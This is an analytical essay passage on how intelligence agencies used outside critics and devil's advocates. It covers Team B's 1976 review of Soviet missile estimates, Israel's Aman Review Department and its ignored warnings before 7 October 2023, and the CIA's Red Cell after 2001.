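The Senate committee thought the technical panels, including the one on missile accuracy, had worked well. Analysts measure accuracy by the circular error probable, the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads land. Soviet accuracy mattered because the United States kept about a thousand Minuteman missiles in hardened silos, which only a near hit could destroy.

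When the Soviets began deploying multiple-warhead missiles in 1974, the agencies estimated their accuracy at about 470 metres at best. At a joint meeting of the panels in September 1976, Roland Herbst of the accuracy panel explained that no one could work out a missile's accuracy from its design, because accuracy depended on the quality of the guidance system. The panel had no data on the guidance systems of the two most important missiles, the SS-18 and SS-19, but it believed that Soviet instruments were better than the estimate assumed.

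The agencies at first disputed the panel's conclusions, but after 1976 their estimates generally assumed an accuracy of about 400 metres. The missiles' actual accuracy was 650 to 700 metres, according to the Soviet records that Podvig used. Team A had therefore already overestimated the missiles' accuracy, and the change after Team B made the error larger.

If a warhead destroys any silo within 400 metres and hits scatter in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the warhead's chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at is 1 − 0.5^(r²/c²), where r is 400 metres and c is the circular error probable. The chance is 50 per cent if c is 400 metres, 39 per cent if it is 470 and about 20 per cent if it is 700. On these assumptions, the agencies' original figure of 470 metres made a single warhead look about twice as dangerous as it was, and the revised figure of 400 metres made it look two and a half times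 as dangerous.

Podvig does not think the revision was very significant by itself. A larger error followed when the Soviets began testing improved versions of the missiles in October 1977. American analysts credited these with an accuracy of 220 to 280 metres, but Soviet planners, using the test results, put it at 350 to 400. Garthoff attributes the later overestimates to these tests, which seemed to go better than expected, rather than to Team B. The two accounts are compatible if Team B influenced the first revision and the tests produced the second. Garthoff also writes that the agencies had tended to underestimate Soviet accuracy in the early 1970s. But Podvig's Soviet figures, which are better evidence, show that they overestimated the accuracy of the missiles deployed from 1974.

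The errors added up. In 1981 the agencies reported that a well-executed Soviet attack with two warheads per silo could already destroy 75 to 80 per cent of the Minuteman force, a level that, by Podvig's calculation, the Soviets barely reached in 1991. The Senate committee could not have known this in 1978, and it was right that the exchange between the technical experts was more open. But both sides lacked the crucial facts, and nobody on either side was assigned to argue that the missiles might be worse than estimated.

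### Where each team had a point

Team B was right, or partly right, about several things. According to the interviews that Burr and Savranskaya describe, the Soviets did seek a lead in land-based missiles, though largely because they thought the Americans were trying to stay ahead. Soviet military leaders also wanted to be able to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent, and kept that option until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. The intelligence agencies had paid too little attention to Soviet civil defence, and admitted in the 1976 estimate that the programme was "more extensive and better developed" than they had thought.

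The panel was also right to criticise the agencies for underestimating Soviet military spending. New evidence, including testimony from someone who had seen the 1970 budget, had recently shown it to be twice the American figure. But the panel also argued that the civilian economy did not effectively limit Soviet forces and probably would not in the foreseeable future. In 1982, CIA analysts found that military spending had grown by only about 2 per cent a year since 1976, and that weapons purchases had been almost flat. Team A had missed this too, and its successors kept reporting growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year until the correction.

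The evidence goes against Pipes on the central question of whether Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war. In the late 1970s he still argued that they rejected the idea of mutual suicide and believed the better-prepared country could win and survive. But a Soviet Defence Ministry study in 1968 had concluded that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. At an exercise in 1972, leaders heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. A general who was present recalled that Brezhnev trembled when he was asked to push a button, and asked whether this was definitely an exercise. These are memories collected around the end of the Cold War from people with reputations to protect, but they fit the missile records. Podvig concludes from those records that the Soviet Union focused on being able to retaliate and never tried to acquire a first-strike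 capability.

Team A's record was poor too, and it had erred in both directions. In December 1957 the agencies expected up to 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but there were four. In 1964 they expected 400 to 700 by mid-1970, but there were 1,371. Pipes's panel concentrated on the underestimates, which had lasted through most of the 1960s. By 1976, however, the agencies had started overestimating again. Garthoff reports that every yearly estimate from 1974 to 1986 overstated how fast the Soviets would modernise their nuclear forces.

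One participant in the joint meeting of the panels said that periods of underestimation tended to follow periods of overestimation. The remark should have worried the organisers more than it seems to have, because they had chosen critics to correct an error that the agencies were no longer making, at least about the pace of new weapons.

Both teams may also have missed part of the explanation for the Soviet build-up. Team A attributed it mainly to deterrence, and Team B to a plan to prevail. The former Soviet officials said that the defence industry was powerful enough to deliver more weapons than the armed services had asked for, and that its managers resisted cuts in missile production because the cuts would cause unemployment. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the interviews, was not entirely persuaded, and soldiers may be inclined to blame industrialists. If the officials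 were right, though, the large number of missiles was weak evidence of Soviet strategy. Garthoff writes that the government had needed a more imaginative "Team C".

### What changed in the estimate and in policy

The agencies issued NIE 11-3/8-76 on 21 December 1976. Its main text suggested that Soviet leaders hoped their nuclear strength would give them more freedom to pursue their foreign policy. All the military intelligence services dissented, calling the Soviet build-up part of a programmed effort to achieve a dominant position in the world. The State Department dissented in the opposite direction. It doubted that Soviet leaders expected the strategic balance to improve enough to change their behaviour substantially.

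Garthoff thinks Team B encouraged the military dissenters and made the CIA more cautious in some of its wording about Soviet aims, but led to no significant changes. The evidence mostly supports him. A January 1977 estimate of Soviet objectives set out the three positions without choosing between them. By March 1980 the main text of NIE 11-3/8 again described approximate parity and mutual deterrence, over the objections of the military services. Podvig gives Team B more credit for the harsher language about Soviet intentions in later estimates, and he may be right about particular passages.

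Defenders of the exercise make larger claims for it. When the *Journal of Policy & Strategy* reprinted extracts from Team B's report in 2025, its introduction credited the report with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat. The extracts left out the sentence explaining that the organisers had deliberately chosen people with sombre views, which had let readers of the original allow for the team's starting point.

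The effect on policy was probably larger, though harder to measure. Some members of the advisory board were helping to organise what became the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned against détente and the arms-control talks. In the late 1970s its supporters warned of a "window of vulnerability" in which Soviet missiles could destroy American missiles in their silos. The idea helped win support for the MX, a new land-based missile, and other weapons. In early 1978 Moynihan observed that Team B's view of Soviet ambitions had gone from "heresy to respectability, if not orthodoxy" in about a year.

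Team B was only one cause of that change. The Soviets were adding about 500 missile warheads a year in the mid-1970s, the tests of 1977 alarmed analysts who had no connection with Pipes, and the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 did more to discredit détente than a secret report could. When Pipes joined the staff of President Reagan's National Security Council in 1981, he asked what the CIA had done with his report, but the new administration did not pursue the matter. The panel's ideas seem to have spread mainly through the press and the members' later work, where the agencies had little chance to answer them.

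### The Senate's verdict and a fairer design

In its February 1978 report, the Senate committee considered outside review of the estimates legitimate and wanted more of it. It found that Team B had made some valid criticisms, especially on technical questions. But it concluded that the choice of members had made the outcome of the panel on objectives "predetermined". The panel had also spent much of its effort attacking old estimates, although the organisers had agreed that it would write alternatives to parts of the current one. The committee recommended that future panels represent a broad range of opinion under closer supervision, and that policymakers define the questions and leave the answers to others.

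Three senators added separate views. Gary Hart thought the committee had been too kind, and called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. He pointed out that agencies could already dissent in the estimate, and that the Defense Department had more people on Team A than either the CIA or the State Department. He also objected to putting worst-case analysis at the centre of an estimate that should give the president a judgment of what was most likely.

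Moynihan replied, in effect, that people who dislike a panel's findings, including the officials it criticises, will always call it biased. He thought the fair test was how well each line of argument had predicted and explained events. Malcolm Wallop similarly objected that the committee had declined to judge which team was right. He thought nobody could assess the quality of an estimate without asking whether it was true, and he was surely right. The panel they were defending has since mostly failed the test they proposed.

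Hart's charge fits the panel on objectives fairly well, though "camouflage" is too strong for a group that stated its selection rule on its opening page. The advisory board had captured the exercise by any reasonable definition. It had a stake in the answer, having already told the president that the estimates were too low, and it helped choose the members and asked a question that only a sombre answer could fully satisfy. The panel's criticisms could still be right, since hostile critics have a strong motive to find real weaknesses, and the agencies' own staff confirmed several of them. The capture did its damage when the panel went from criticising the estimate to offering its own, because readers could not tell how much of the alarm came from the evidence and how much from the choice of members.

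A better design would have begun with a different question, such as what the Soviet leaders were trying to achieve and what evidence would distinguish the most likely answers. It would also have included a second outside panel of people who thought the estimates too alarming. The committee preferred panels with mixed membership, but Wallop had reason to fear that mixed groups would produce hedged compromises. He wanted separate teams, "each making the best possible case" from the evidence. By that standard, appointing only one team on objectives was a mistake.

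Pipes's own panel proposed some of the other improvements. It recommended to the board that each major estimate include a review of the previous two to ten years of estimates on the subject, written by analysts who had not worked on them. Such a review, if published, would have shown readers in 1976 that the agencies had overestimated as well as underestimated. The panel also wanted a new outside team perhaps every second year, with different members each time. These teams would report directly to the president and the Secretaries of State and Defense, with no revision by the agencies. This would prevent the agencies from weakening the critics' work, but it would also leave a one-sided panel even less constrained.

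A second panel would probably have helped most with the Backfire bomber, civil defence and Soviet intentions, because Team B's own papers and the State Department's dissents already contained evidence for a calmer view. The Americans lacked the data to estimate missile accuracy correctly, and no panel could have supplied it. But a team assigned to argue that the missiles were less accurate than the agencies believed might at least have made Bush and his analysts treat the 470-metre estimate as a guess that could be too high or too low.

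## Whether a permanent office is heard: Israel's Review Department

Team B broke up after its three panels reported. Israel set up a permanent office of critics, the Review Department, inside its military intelligence service, Aman, after Egypt and Syria surprised it in October 1973. The department challenges the assessments that Aman's Research Division writes for the army and the government. Its Aramaic nickname, *Ipcha Mistabra*, means "the contrary is probable". It has more independence than the devil's advocates that American officials considered after the same war, so its history is a good test of whether independence gets a critic heard.

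### The surprise of October 1973

In 1973 Aman alone was responsible for warning Israel of war. Its officers reasoned that Egypt could not retake the Sinai peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967, while the Israeli air force controlled the sky. They concluded that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft that could bomb Israel's airbases, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Agents in Egypt had also reported that the country's generals thought the same way, as Bar-Joseph (2025) explains in *בין שני כישלונות* ("Between Two Failures").

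In late October 1972 President Anwar Sadat told those generals that he would go to war without waiting for more weapons. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, obtained a record of the meeting. Aman's director, Eli Zeira, and the head of his Egyptian branch still refused to accept that Egypt might attack without the aircraft. In April 1973 excellent sources warned of an attack in mid-May. Egypt postponed it because Syria wanted stronger air defences first, and Aman became surer of its view when May passed quietly. By early October every kind of source pointed to an Egyptian crossing of the Suez Canal. Aman explained the preparations as an exercise. When they stopped looking like one, about a day before the war, it attributed them to fear of an Israeli attack.

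Israel's leaders also expected to have several days' warning of any war. Zeira had promised this to the cabinet in April, relying on listening devices hidden in Egypt. His promise made a mistaken assessment seem less dangerous than it was, and Aman then failed to use the devices.

Some Israelis read the signs of war correctly in 1973. Binyamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant on the intelligence staff of the army's Southern Command, gave warnings that his superiors ignored. The head of naval intelligence noticed unusual movements of Egyptian ships and sent the fleet a war warning, according to Oren's *Whatever Happened to Alternative Views in Intelligence Analysis?* (2022). But Aman's leaders could keep dissenting views like these from having influence.

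### What the Agranat Commission asked for and what Aman built

A government-appointed commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court, found that Aman's dominance of the assessment process was a main cause of the failure. *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* (Roll, 2025) lists the commission's four proposals for the intelligence agencies: the prime minister should have an intelligence adviser from outside the military, the Foreign Ministry should have a stronger research unit, the Mossad should have its own analysis unit, and Aman should confine its research to military matters.

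The devil's-advocate office is not on that list. The evidence suggests that Aman created it, though some accounts credit the commission. Oren mentions the office separately from the commission's main proposals. Yoni Hertz, a former division head in the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, writes in *על הפתעה, מסגור ומחקר מודיעיני* ("On Surprise, Framing and Intelligence Research") that people in Aman saw after the war that their research needed an outside check. In *הסערה המושלמת* ("The Perfect Storm", 2025), Yosef Kuperwasser, who headed the Research Division until 2006, also counts the office among the tools Aman developed.

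The commission wanted to break Aman's near-monopoly by giving other agencies the staff and authority to disagree with it. The Review Department criticized Aman's work from within, which left the near-monopoly in place. Of the remedies, this one took the least power from Aman, because its director would still decide how much weight to give the criticism.

The commission's own proposals had little success. Zvi Zamir, who headed the Mossad during the war, blamed Aman's resistance and rivalry among ministers, who did not want the prime minister to gain so much authority over intelligence. Kuperwasser (2007), in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*, writes that several attempts to appoint an adviser failed because all three agencies opposed the idea and prime ministers did not want a go-between. The Mossad and the Foreign Ministry did get analysts, and the army's regional commands began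 to write their own assessments, but Aman remained the country's main source of strategic judgment.

Fear of repeating the error also changed how Aman wrote. Oren recalls that Zeira's successor, Shlomo Gazit, once gave the defence minister 18 possible explanations of Syria's intentions, so that nobody could accuse him of complacency. An intelligence service can avoid being wrong by listing so many possibilities, but its readers learn very little.

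### Independence on paper

Aman set out the office's tasks in writing in 1975, and since 1983 the office has reported directly to Aman's director. According to Amos Gilboa, a former head of the Research Division, the office has the right to choose its own subjects and to see the raw intelligence as well as the finished assessments. He adds that nobody may alter its papers, which go to national leaders as well as to Aman.

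These rights deal with most of the weaknesses in the American schemes. The Israeli office needs nobody's permission to object, unlike the devil's advocate in General Wilson's compromise, and it can take its objections to the analysts' superiors, unlike Shryock's challengers. It is also harder to capture than Team B was, because no outsider chooses its question.

In his 2007 account, written for American readers, Kuperwasser said that some of the office's papers argued against a particular assessment by the Research Division, while others explored a sudden change for the worse that the defence establishment thought unlikely. He called the staff very experienced and creative, and wrote that the analysts respected them and that readers gave their conclusions "strong consideration". Because he had spent five years in charge of the people whom the office criticised, he knew how they treated its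 papers, but he also had a motive to present them as open-minded.

The office's historians, Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza, divide its first five decades into four periods of rise and decline. INSS's reviewer reports that the office's reorganisations partly reflected how much each director of Military Intelligence valued it. Tamir Hayman, who held that post from 2018 to 2021, decided to make the office a civilian body. Civilian critics have no military promotion to lose, but they may have less influence in an organisation run by officers. It is unclear how far the change went, since press reports about 2023 still describe the staff as officers.

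By October 2023 the Review Department had only two people, and they could challenge only the Research Division's assessments, not the work of the rest of Aman, according to an Army Radio report relayed in All Israel News' *IDF implements radical changes in its intelligence branch after Oct 7 failures*. The historians describe failed attempts to establish a similar critic in the Shin Bet, in the Mossad and for the whole intelligence community.

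### The withdrawal from Lebanon and the surprises of 2006

The clearest early case is Israel's withdrawal from southern Lebanon in May 2000. Israeli troops had been in the country for 18 years, and Ehud Barak had promised in his election campaign to bring them home. The Research Division expected things to get worse afterwards and thought Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed movement fighting the Israelis there, might seriously threaten northern Israel. The Review Department argued that a withdrawal would help bring about a kind of armistice, because Hezbollah wanted a place in Lebanese politics.

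The department's head at the time, identified only as Colonel K, explained the reasoning in 2015. He believed that Hezbollah secretly wanted the Israelis to stay, because fighting them was its reason for existing, and that their departure would be a disaster for it. As this case shows, a devil's advocate can be more optimistic than the view he challenges. The army's chief of staff supported the gloomier view, so contradicting it took some courage.

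The dissent probably did not cause Barak's decision, though he did what it implied. The BESA Center's *The Intelligence Dimension of the IDF's Flight from South Lebanon* (2020) suggests that he may have accepted the dissent, but it also cites Gilboa's finding that he made the basic decision without consulting the intelligence services. They had no place in his planning group, and he had made his promise before becoming prime minister.

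Both forecasts were partly right. The border stayed fairly quiet for six years, apart from occasional attacks, which fits the department's forecast. But Hezbollah used those years to fortify the area and collect rockets, which fits the Research Division's forecast, and Israel and Hezbollah went to war in July 2006. The BESA article, by a retired Aman analyst, calls the withdrawal a mistake and argues that hardly anyone in Israeli intelligence questioned the belief that Hezbollah mainly wanted to free Lebanese land. If so, the department disputed the Research Division's conclusion but shared one of its central assumptions.

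Two surprises of 2006 are harder to interpret. In January the Islamist movement Hamas won the Palestinian parliamentary election, although most observers had expected its rival Fatah to stay ahead. In July Hezbollah hit an Israeli warship off Beirut with a C-802 anti-ship cruise missile, killing four sailors. The navy had not expected Hezbollah to have such a weapon, and the crew had not fully activated the ship's defences.

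These outcomes alone don't show what the Review Department contributed. The ship would have been just as exposed whether the navy had ignored the department's warning of the missile or the department had been surprised too. Researchers would need the department's papers and evidence of who read them to tell which happened, and Aman still keeps some of the relevant documents secret. The historians include a chapter of recollections by four people who led the department or held senior posts in it, covering the missile, the Lebanon withdrawal, the discovery of Syria's nuclear reactor and the Arab uprisings of 2011. These insiders' accounts are useful, but three of the four subjects are well-remembered surprises or discoveries, and people are less likely to recount dissents that turned out to be wrong.

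### Four warnings in September 2023

By 2023 the prevailing view in Aman was that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. Analysts thought the fighting of May 2021 had deterred Hamas and that it was concentrating on governing. In September 2022 Aman's director, Aharon Haliva, said publicly that the quiet would probably last at least five more years.

The head of the Review Department challenged this assessment in the last weeks before the attack of 7 October 2023. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because events were turning against it. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank, was showing signs of recovery. He made this case in papers he circulated on 21 and 26 September, at Aman's annual strategic assessment session on 26 September, and at a weekly discussion before Haliva the next day.

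The officer described all this in a letter of 3 December 2023, which Channel 12 obtained, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He wrote that the two papers were "widely distributed among all decision-makers in the military and the political echelon". Nothing suggests that anyone changed the assessment or strengthened the border in response.

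Kuperwasser wrote in 2025 that nobody knew whether the department had published a different view of Hamas, and that if it had, no one had been influenced. The officer's letter is better evidence of whether the department had published one. He wrote the letter after the disaster and had good reason to defend himself, but he gave dates for papers with many recipients and meetings with many witnesses, so colleagues could easily have exposed an invention. The letter is weaker evidence of how firmly he had argued his view or how many recipients read the papers.

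His thesis was also much less specific than later accounts of an ignored warning may suggest. Israel had obtained versions of Hamas's actual attack plan in 2018 and 2022. The plan, which the Israelis called "Jericho Wall", was to defeat the army division guarding the Gaza border and capture towns in southern Israel. The officer's account of his warnings mentions a confrontation, but not this plan, an invasion or a date. Earlier confrontations had consisted largely of rocket fire and Israeli air strikes, so a minister who fully accepted his argument could have prepared for another confrontation of that kind.

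Southern Command's worst-case scenario was an infiltration by about 70 fighters in two places. On 7 October about 5,000 attackers broke through and killed more than 1,160 people. The September papers alone could not have closed the gap between that scenario and the actual attack.

They did, however, challenge the premise that the rest of the assessment depended on. The night before the attack, Israel detected that Hamas fighters had switched on Israeli SIM cards and were disappearing into tunnels. Officers who believed that Hamas wanted quiet could explain such signs as precautions. If the September papers had left them less certain, they might have reinforced the border or moved people away from it. Nobody can know whether they would have, but a correct argument about Hamas's motives might have been useful even without details of the plan.

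About two weeks before the attack, the general in charge of Southern Command, Yaron Finkelman, asked Aman to re-examine its view of Hamas. According to Kuperwasser, Aman gave the task to the head of the Research Division's Palestinian desk, who was responsible for the existing assessment, rather than to the Review Department. The desk head concluded that there was no reason to change it. The Review Department, Aman's permanent office for checking such judgments, was arguing for the opposite view at the time.

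### What the army's inquiries found

The army published its main inquiries in February 2025. *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* (Zitun) reports that investigators concluded nobody had detected any sign of the attack in advance, "not even at the lowest intelligence level", and that the army had made no systematic effort to challenge its idea of Hamas. The Center for Israel Education (2025) lists a lack of critical internal review among the findings.

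These conclusions are hard to reconcile with the existence of an office whose whole job was to challenge such ideas and whose head had done so four times in a week. The investigators may have meant that nobody foresaw this particular attack, which would be consistent with his vague thesis. They may also have thought that two people writing papers was not a systematic effort. Either way, the army could describe its failure without mentioning the department, which suggests that the department had very little influence.

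Kuperwasser's account is more useful here because he goes through the safeguards that Aman adopted after 1973 and describes their condition half a century later:

| Safeguard | Purpose | Condition by October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Review Department | Argue the opposite of the Research Division's assessment, above all on the danger of war | It had lost weight, and readers paid less attention |
| Several assessing bodies | Give leaders independent judgments from the army's commands and other agencies | At least five bodies shared responsibility for warning of an attack from Gaza, and all were wrong |
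| "Different opinion" papers | Make anyone who disagrees with Aman's assessment tell everyone else | Analysts hardly ever wrote them, and nobody published one before the attack |
| Warning indicators and a daily warning meeting | List enemy actions that require a warning even if they have an innocent explanation | As far as Kuperwasser knows, neither had been in use for a long time |

The second row counts against the Agranat Commission's remedy. Israel eventually had several bodies that could contradict one another about Gaza, but Kuperwasser writes that they relied on similar information and methods. Only one concentrated on threats along the border. Shryock had warned that rival groups of analysts help little if they share a blind spot.

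A devil's advocate has to persuade somebody, whereas a list of indicators requires Aman to issue a warning if an enemy does certain things, whatever its analysts believe about the enemy's intentions. In the invented case of the neighbour's autumn exercise, moving ammunition forward might trigger a warning by itself. This practice produces more false alarms, which may be why it lapsed.

A panel under the retired general Sami Turgeman later examined 25 of the inquiries and interviewed about 80 officials, according to Lappin in *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*. It judged many of the inquiries inadequate and named six main causes of the disaster, including a false picture of Hamas and a failure to deal with the Jericho Wall plan. Fabian reports in *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF's handling of intel on Hamas attack* that the army had never investigated what happened to the intelligence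 on the plan. In November 2025 the chief of staff gave another retired general, Roni Numa, two months to find out.

Numa was still working on the investigation in July 2026, when he spoke about it publicly, according to Israel National News. Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* notes that his mandate covers military officials but not political leaders. Helm (2026) reported in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* that the government had not set up a state commission of inquiry by the third anniversary. The officer said that ministers were among those who received the September papers, so no official body has yet examined what the ministers did with them.

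### Why nobody acted

The department may have failed because it was too small, because its dissent had become routine, or because its readers had already made up their minds.

The department's small size probably explains why its thesis was so general. Its head argued from diplomacy and Palestinian politics, which anyone could follow in the newspapers. Much more alarming material existed elsewhere in the system. Soldiers watching the border had reported Hamas's training, Israel had the attack plan, and on 12 September Hamas had rehearsed the whole operation in an exercise it usually held in December. A larger staff, with authority to examine the work of collectors and field units, might have connected this evidence and argued that Hamas was preparing an invasion.

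But people who had evidence were not heard either. A non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, Aman's signals-intelligence unit, had warned of Hamas's preparations in the months before the attack. Kuperwasser writes that her warnings did not reach the higher levels because she sent them to a limited list of recipients. The department's papers did reach those levels, but the department did not have her evidence. Kuperwasser believes that a formal "different opinion" paper would have taken her warning to senior officers and forced them to respond. The reception of the department's own papers makes it doubtful, at least, that such a paper would have forced a response.

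The second explanation is that the department's dissent was **routine**. Kuperwasser attributes its loss of influence mainly to readers knowing that its contrary assessments did not necessarily reflect what its staff believed. Charlan Nemeth found the same problem in the laboratory, and James Thomson saw it in the treatment of George Ball. The officer called the thesis "my central claim" in his letter, and he may well have been convinced of it. But a general who opened the paper of 21 September knew that the author's job was to contradict the assessment, and would have expected a similar paper in any month.

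The department could mark each paper as either an exercise or what it really believes. Readers would then know when to worry, but they would also have an excuse to skip the exercises. A head of department who marked a paper as their own view would also lose the protection that an assigned role is supposed to give.

Hertz's deeper objection is that the department is an artificial mechanism that cannot break a fixed way of seeing an enemy. In his view, Israeli analysts mostly explain an enemy's behaviour by interpretation, a method that lets a capable writer make a hypothesis and its opposite equally convincing. A persuasive paper against the prevailing assessment therefore proves little. Hertz would make criticism part of every study by requiring analysts to set out all the courses of action open to the enemy, give them probabilities that add up to 100 per cent, and revise their theory whenever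 it failed to predict what the enemy did.

This would have made the September argument easier to use. A general can do little with a paper arguing that the opposite is true, but might reinforce the border after reading that the chance of an attack within a month was one in ten. Hertz reports that he applied the method successfully in the Shin Bet, though he is judging his own work. The probabilities may only express an analyst's confidence, a weakness he partly acknowledges. Analysts who were sure that Hamas wanted quiet could have written "2 per cent" beside an invasion and felt that they had considered it.

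Dissenters without an assigned role also failed to persuade decision-makers, so routine cannot be the whole explanation. In June 2023 Kuperwasser, long retired from Aman, published a paper calling for Israel to demilitarise Gaza. Decision-makers told him that all the professionals were convinced Hamas was deterred. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) includes the silencing of such dissenters among the three causes in its title.

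The remaining explanation is that **readers were already committed** to a view. Stein (2024) argues in *Bringing Politics Back In* that leaders' worldviews and political priorities explain whether they challenge, discount or ignore warnings. In Israel these priorities favoured the prevailing assessment. Roll writes that the belief that Hamas was deterred came to a considerable extent from the political leadership, which had built its Palestinian policy on it. According to Bar-Joseph, that policy kept Hamas in power in Gaza as a counterweight to the Palestinian Authority, so that Israel could avoid negotiations over a Palestinian state. Three months before the attack, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told the army to concentrate on Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank and to calm the Gaza front. Anyone who accepted the department's argument would have had to reconsider both the policy and these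 military priorities.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from warnings that were neither routine nor from a small office. Between March and July 2023 Aman sent Netanyahu four letters, two of them from the head of the Research Division, warning that the conflict within Israel over the government's judicial reforms was making the country look weak to its enemies. In July the head of the Shin Bet telephoned him to give "a strategic warning of war". These were the country's most senior intelligence officials, and they were speaking for their agencies and plainly meant what they said. Kuperwasser writes that it is not known how far anyone prepared for war as a result, and the reforms went ahead. The letters mostly concerned Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank and did not mention Gaza as a likely front, so they are evidence of how leaders received unwelcome warnings, not of what those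 leaders knew about Hamas.

Aman was also committed to its view of Hamas. Amit Saar, who headed the Research Division, later said that he could not have changed his idea of Hamas in one night, despite the information that arrived before the attack. The Review Department had addressed him and his colleagues ten days earlier, but that was still little time to undo a judgment they had held for years. In *50 years and one day*, Milshtein (2026) sees the same habits as in 1973, including groupthink and contempt for the enemy, among people who had spent decades studying that failure.

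Finkelman's request for a second look is the main evidence against this explanation, because it shows that at least one of the most important readers was willing to reconsider. He had also taken the Jericho Wall plan seriously in July 2022, when, as head of operations, he ordered preparations for a war based on it, though nothing came of the order. His doubts might have grown if the Review Department had answered him, but it had no power over who answered his question.

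The warnings therefore seem to have had no effect mainly because their readers had already made up their minds. The papers were also easier to dismiss because they were routine, and vaguer than they needed to be because the department lacked staff. These conclusions are tentative because they rest on how leaders responded to other warnings and on the recollections of dissenters.

### A bigger office and the same readers

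Aman has reportedly responded by strengthening the department. According to All Israel News, in early 2025 Aman was adding staff to the department and extending its authority from the Research Division to all of Aman's units. The department's head was also to become a brigadier general, the same rank as the head of the Research Division. The story relies on Army Radio, which the military runs, and gives no figure for the new staff. Later official statements are more general. Fabian reports that the chief of staff, summarising the Turgeman panel's lessons in November 2025, wanted stronger "professional processes" in the Intelligence Directorate. This is consistent with a larger department, but the expansion and the promotion remain unconfirmed.

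The changes, if they have happened, mainly enlarge the department. A larger department that can examine Unit 8200's work might find a warning like the non-commissioned officer's and take it to people who would otherwise never see it. The higher rank may help in meetings, though in 2023 the department's head already had access to the annual session and to Aman's director. Neither change gives a minister a reason to read a paper that contradicts government policy.

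In *השאלה איננה איך החדר נראה, אלא איך מדברים בו* ("The Question Is Not How the Room Looks but How People Talk in It"), Ofer Shelah, a former member of Israel's parliament, traces the failures of both 1973 and 2023 to rigid hierarchy, conformist discussion and hidden politicisation, and argues that new structures alone cannot fix them. He is probably right, but a few rules might make dissent harder to ignore. When a commander asks for a second look at an assessment, the Review Department could do it instead of the desk that wrote the assessment. Aman's director could also be required to answer the department's most serious challenges in writing and name the evidence that would change his mind. If Haliva had done so on 27 September 2023, he might have named an early full-scale exercise or the mass activation of Israeli SIM cards. By then Hamas had already held such an exercise, and it activated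 the SIM cards ten days later.

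## American red teams since 2001 and the decisions they reached

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA created the Red Cell, a standing unit of contrarians. Other American challenges of the period were narrower. In 2002 a Pentagon group argued that Iraq was working with al-Qaeda, and in 2011 a small team checked the evidence that Osama bin Laden was living in a particular house in Pakistan. The October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons had no appointed critic, but some contributing agencies disagreed with it.

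| Challenge | Who asked for it | What the challengers could see | When it arrived | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Cell, from September 2001 | The CIA's director | The same reporting as other analysts, on subjects the unit chose | All year round, later timed to the president's diary | Senior readers liked it, but none is known to have changed a decision because of it |
| Pentagon group, 2002 | Defense Department leaders who already suspected a link | The agencies' reports and finished analysis | August and September 2002, about six months before the invasion of Iraq | The agencies kept their view, but White House officials heard a stronger case for a link |
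| State Department dissent, October 2002 | Nobody | Evidence that the agencies shared | In the estimate itself, about ten days before Congress voted on the war | Nothing that anyone has traced |
| Bin Laden review, April 2011 | The White House | The CIA's case | Days before the raid | The president heard lower probabilities and kept to the plan |

### A unit meant to annoy

Around midnight on 12 September 2001, George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, told two senior colleagues that he wanted a group to challenge conventional wisdom. According to an account reproduced on the blog Isegoria, he wanted it to tell him things others didn't and make senior officials uncomfortable. The unit, called the Red Cell, was at work the next morning. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* partly credits its creation to lessons from William Colby's failed scheme of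 the 1970s.

Tenet wanted people who did not know the subject, and the unit's first six or seven members included no terrorism experts and only one Middle East specialist. Paul Frandano, who helped run the unit for its first four years, said that Tenet "charged us to piss off senior analysts". His fellow chief, Robert Ovelmen, had joined the CIA in 1980 and stayed in the post until he retired, so he had little reason to worry about promotion.

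The members wrote three-page memos with titles such as "How Usama Might Try to Sink the US Economy". In "The View from Usama's Cave" they guessed what bin Laden might be thinking, which is red teaming in the strict sense. The CIA stamped the memos differently from its ordinary papers so that nobody would mistake them for its considered judgment. The memos also skipped coordination, in which every agency has to agree to a text. One official approved them and rarely rejected any.

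Some of this work offered advice on persuasion rather than challenging an assessment. In a March 2010 memo, which WikiLeaks published, the Red Cell questioned the comfortable assumption that French and German voters would stay indifferent to the war in Afghanistan, warning that they might turn against it. The rest of the memo suggested messages that might keep their support, including having Afghan women speak about what they stood to lose.

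The best evidence on the unit's influence comes from Micah Zenko, who spent five years on his book *Red Team* (2015) and conducted more than 200 interviews for it. At the book's launch, recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team*, Zenko said that former Secretary of Defense Robert Gates and former national security adviser Stephen Hadley had told him they read every Red Cell memo they received. The memos made them think differently, "even if for a moment". Richard Haass, who chaired the event, had also read the memos when he worked at the State Department, and remembered them as "almost like a little bit of a break" from the usual intelligence.

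This is good evidence that busy people read the memos, which many official critics never achieve, but poor evidence that the memos improved decisions. In Zenko's account, neither Gates nor Hadley named a decision that a memo had changed, and Zenko said the effect is often temporary because readers return to their old habits. Philip Mudd, a senior counterterrorism official when the unit began, did not object to what it wrote but would ask, "So what exactly do you want me to do with this?" A memo on how bin Laden might attack the economy can be imaginative without answering that question.

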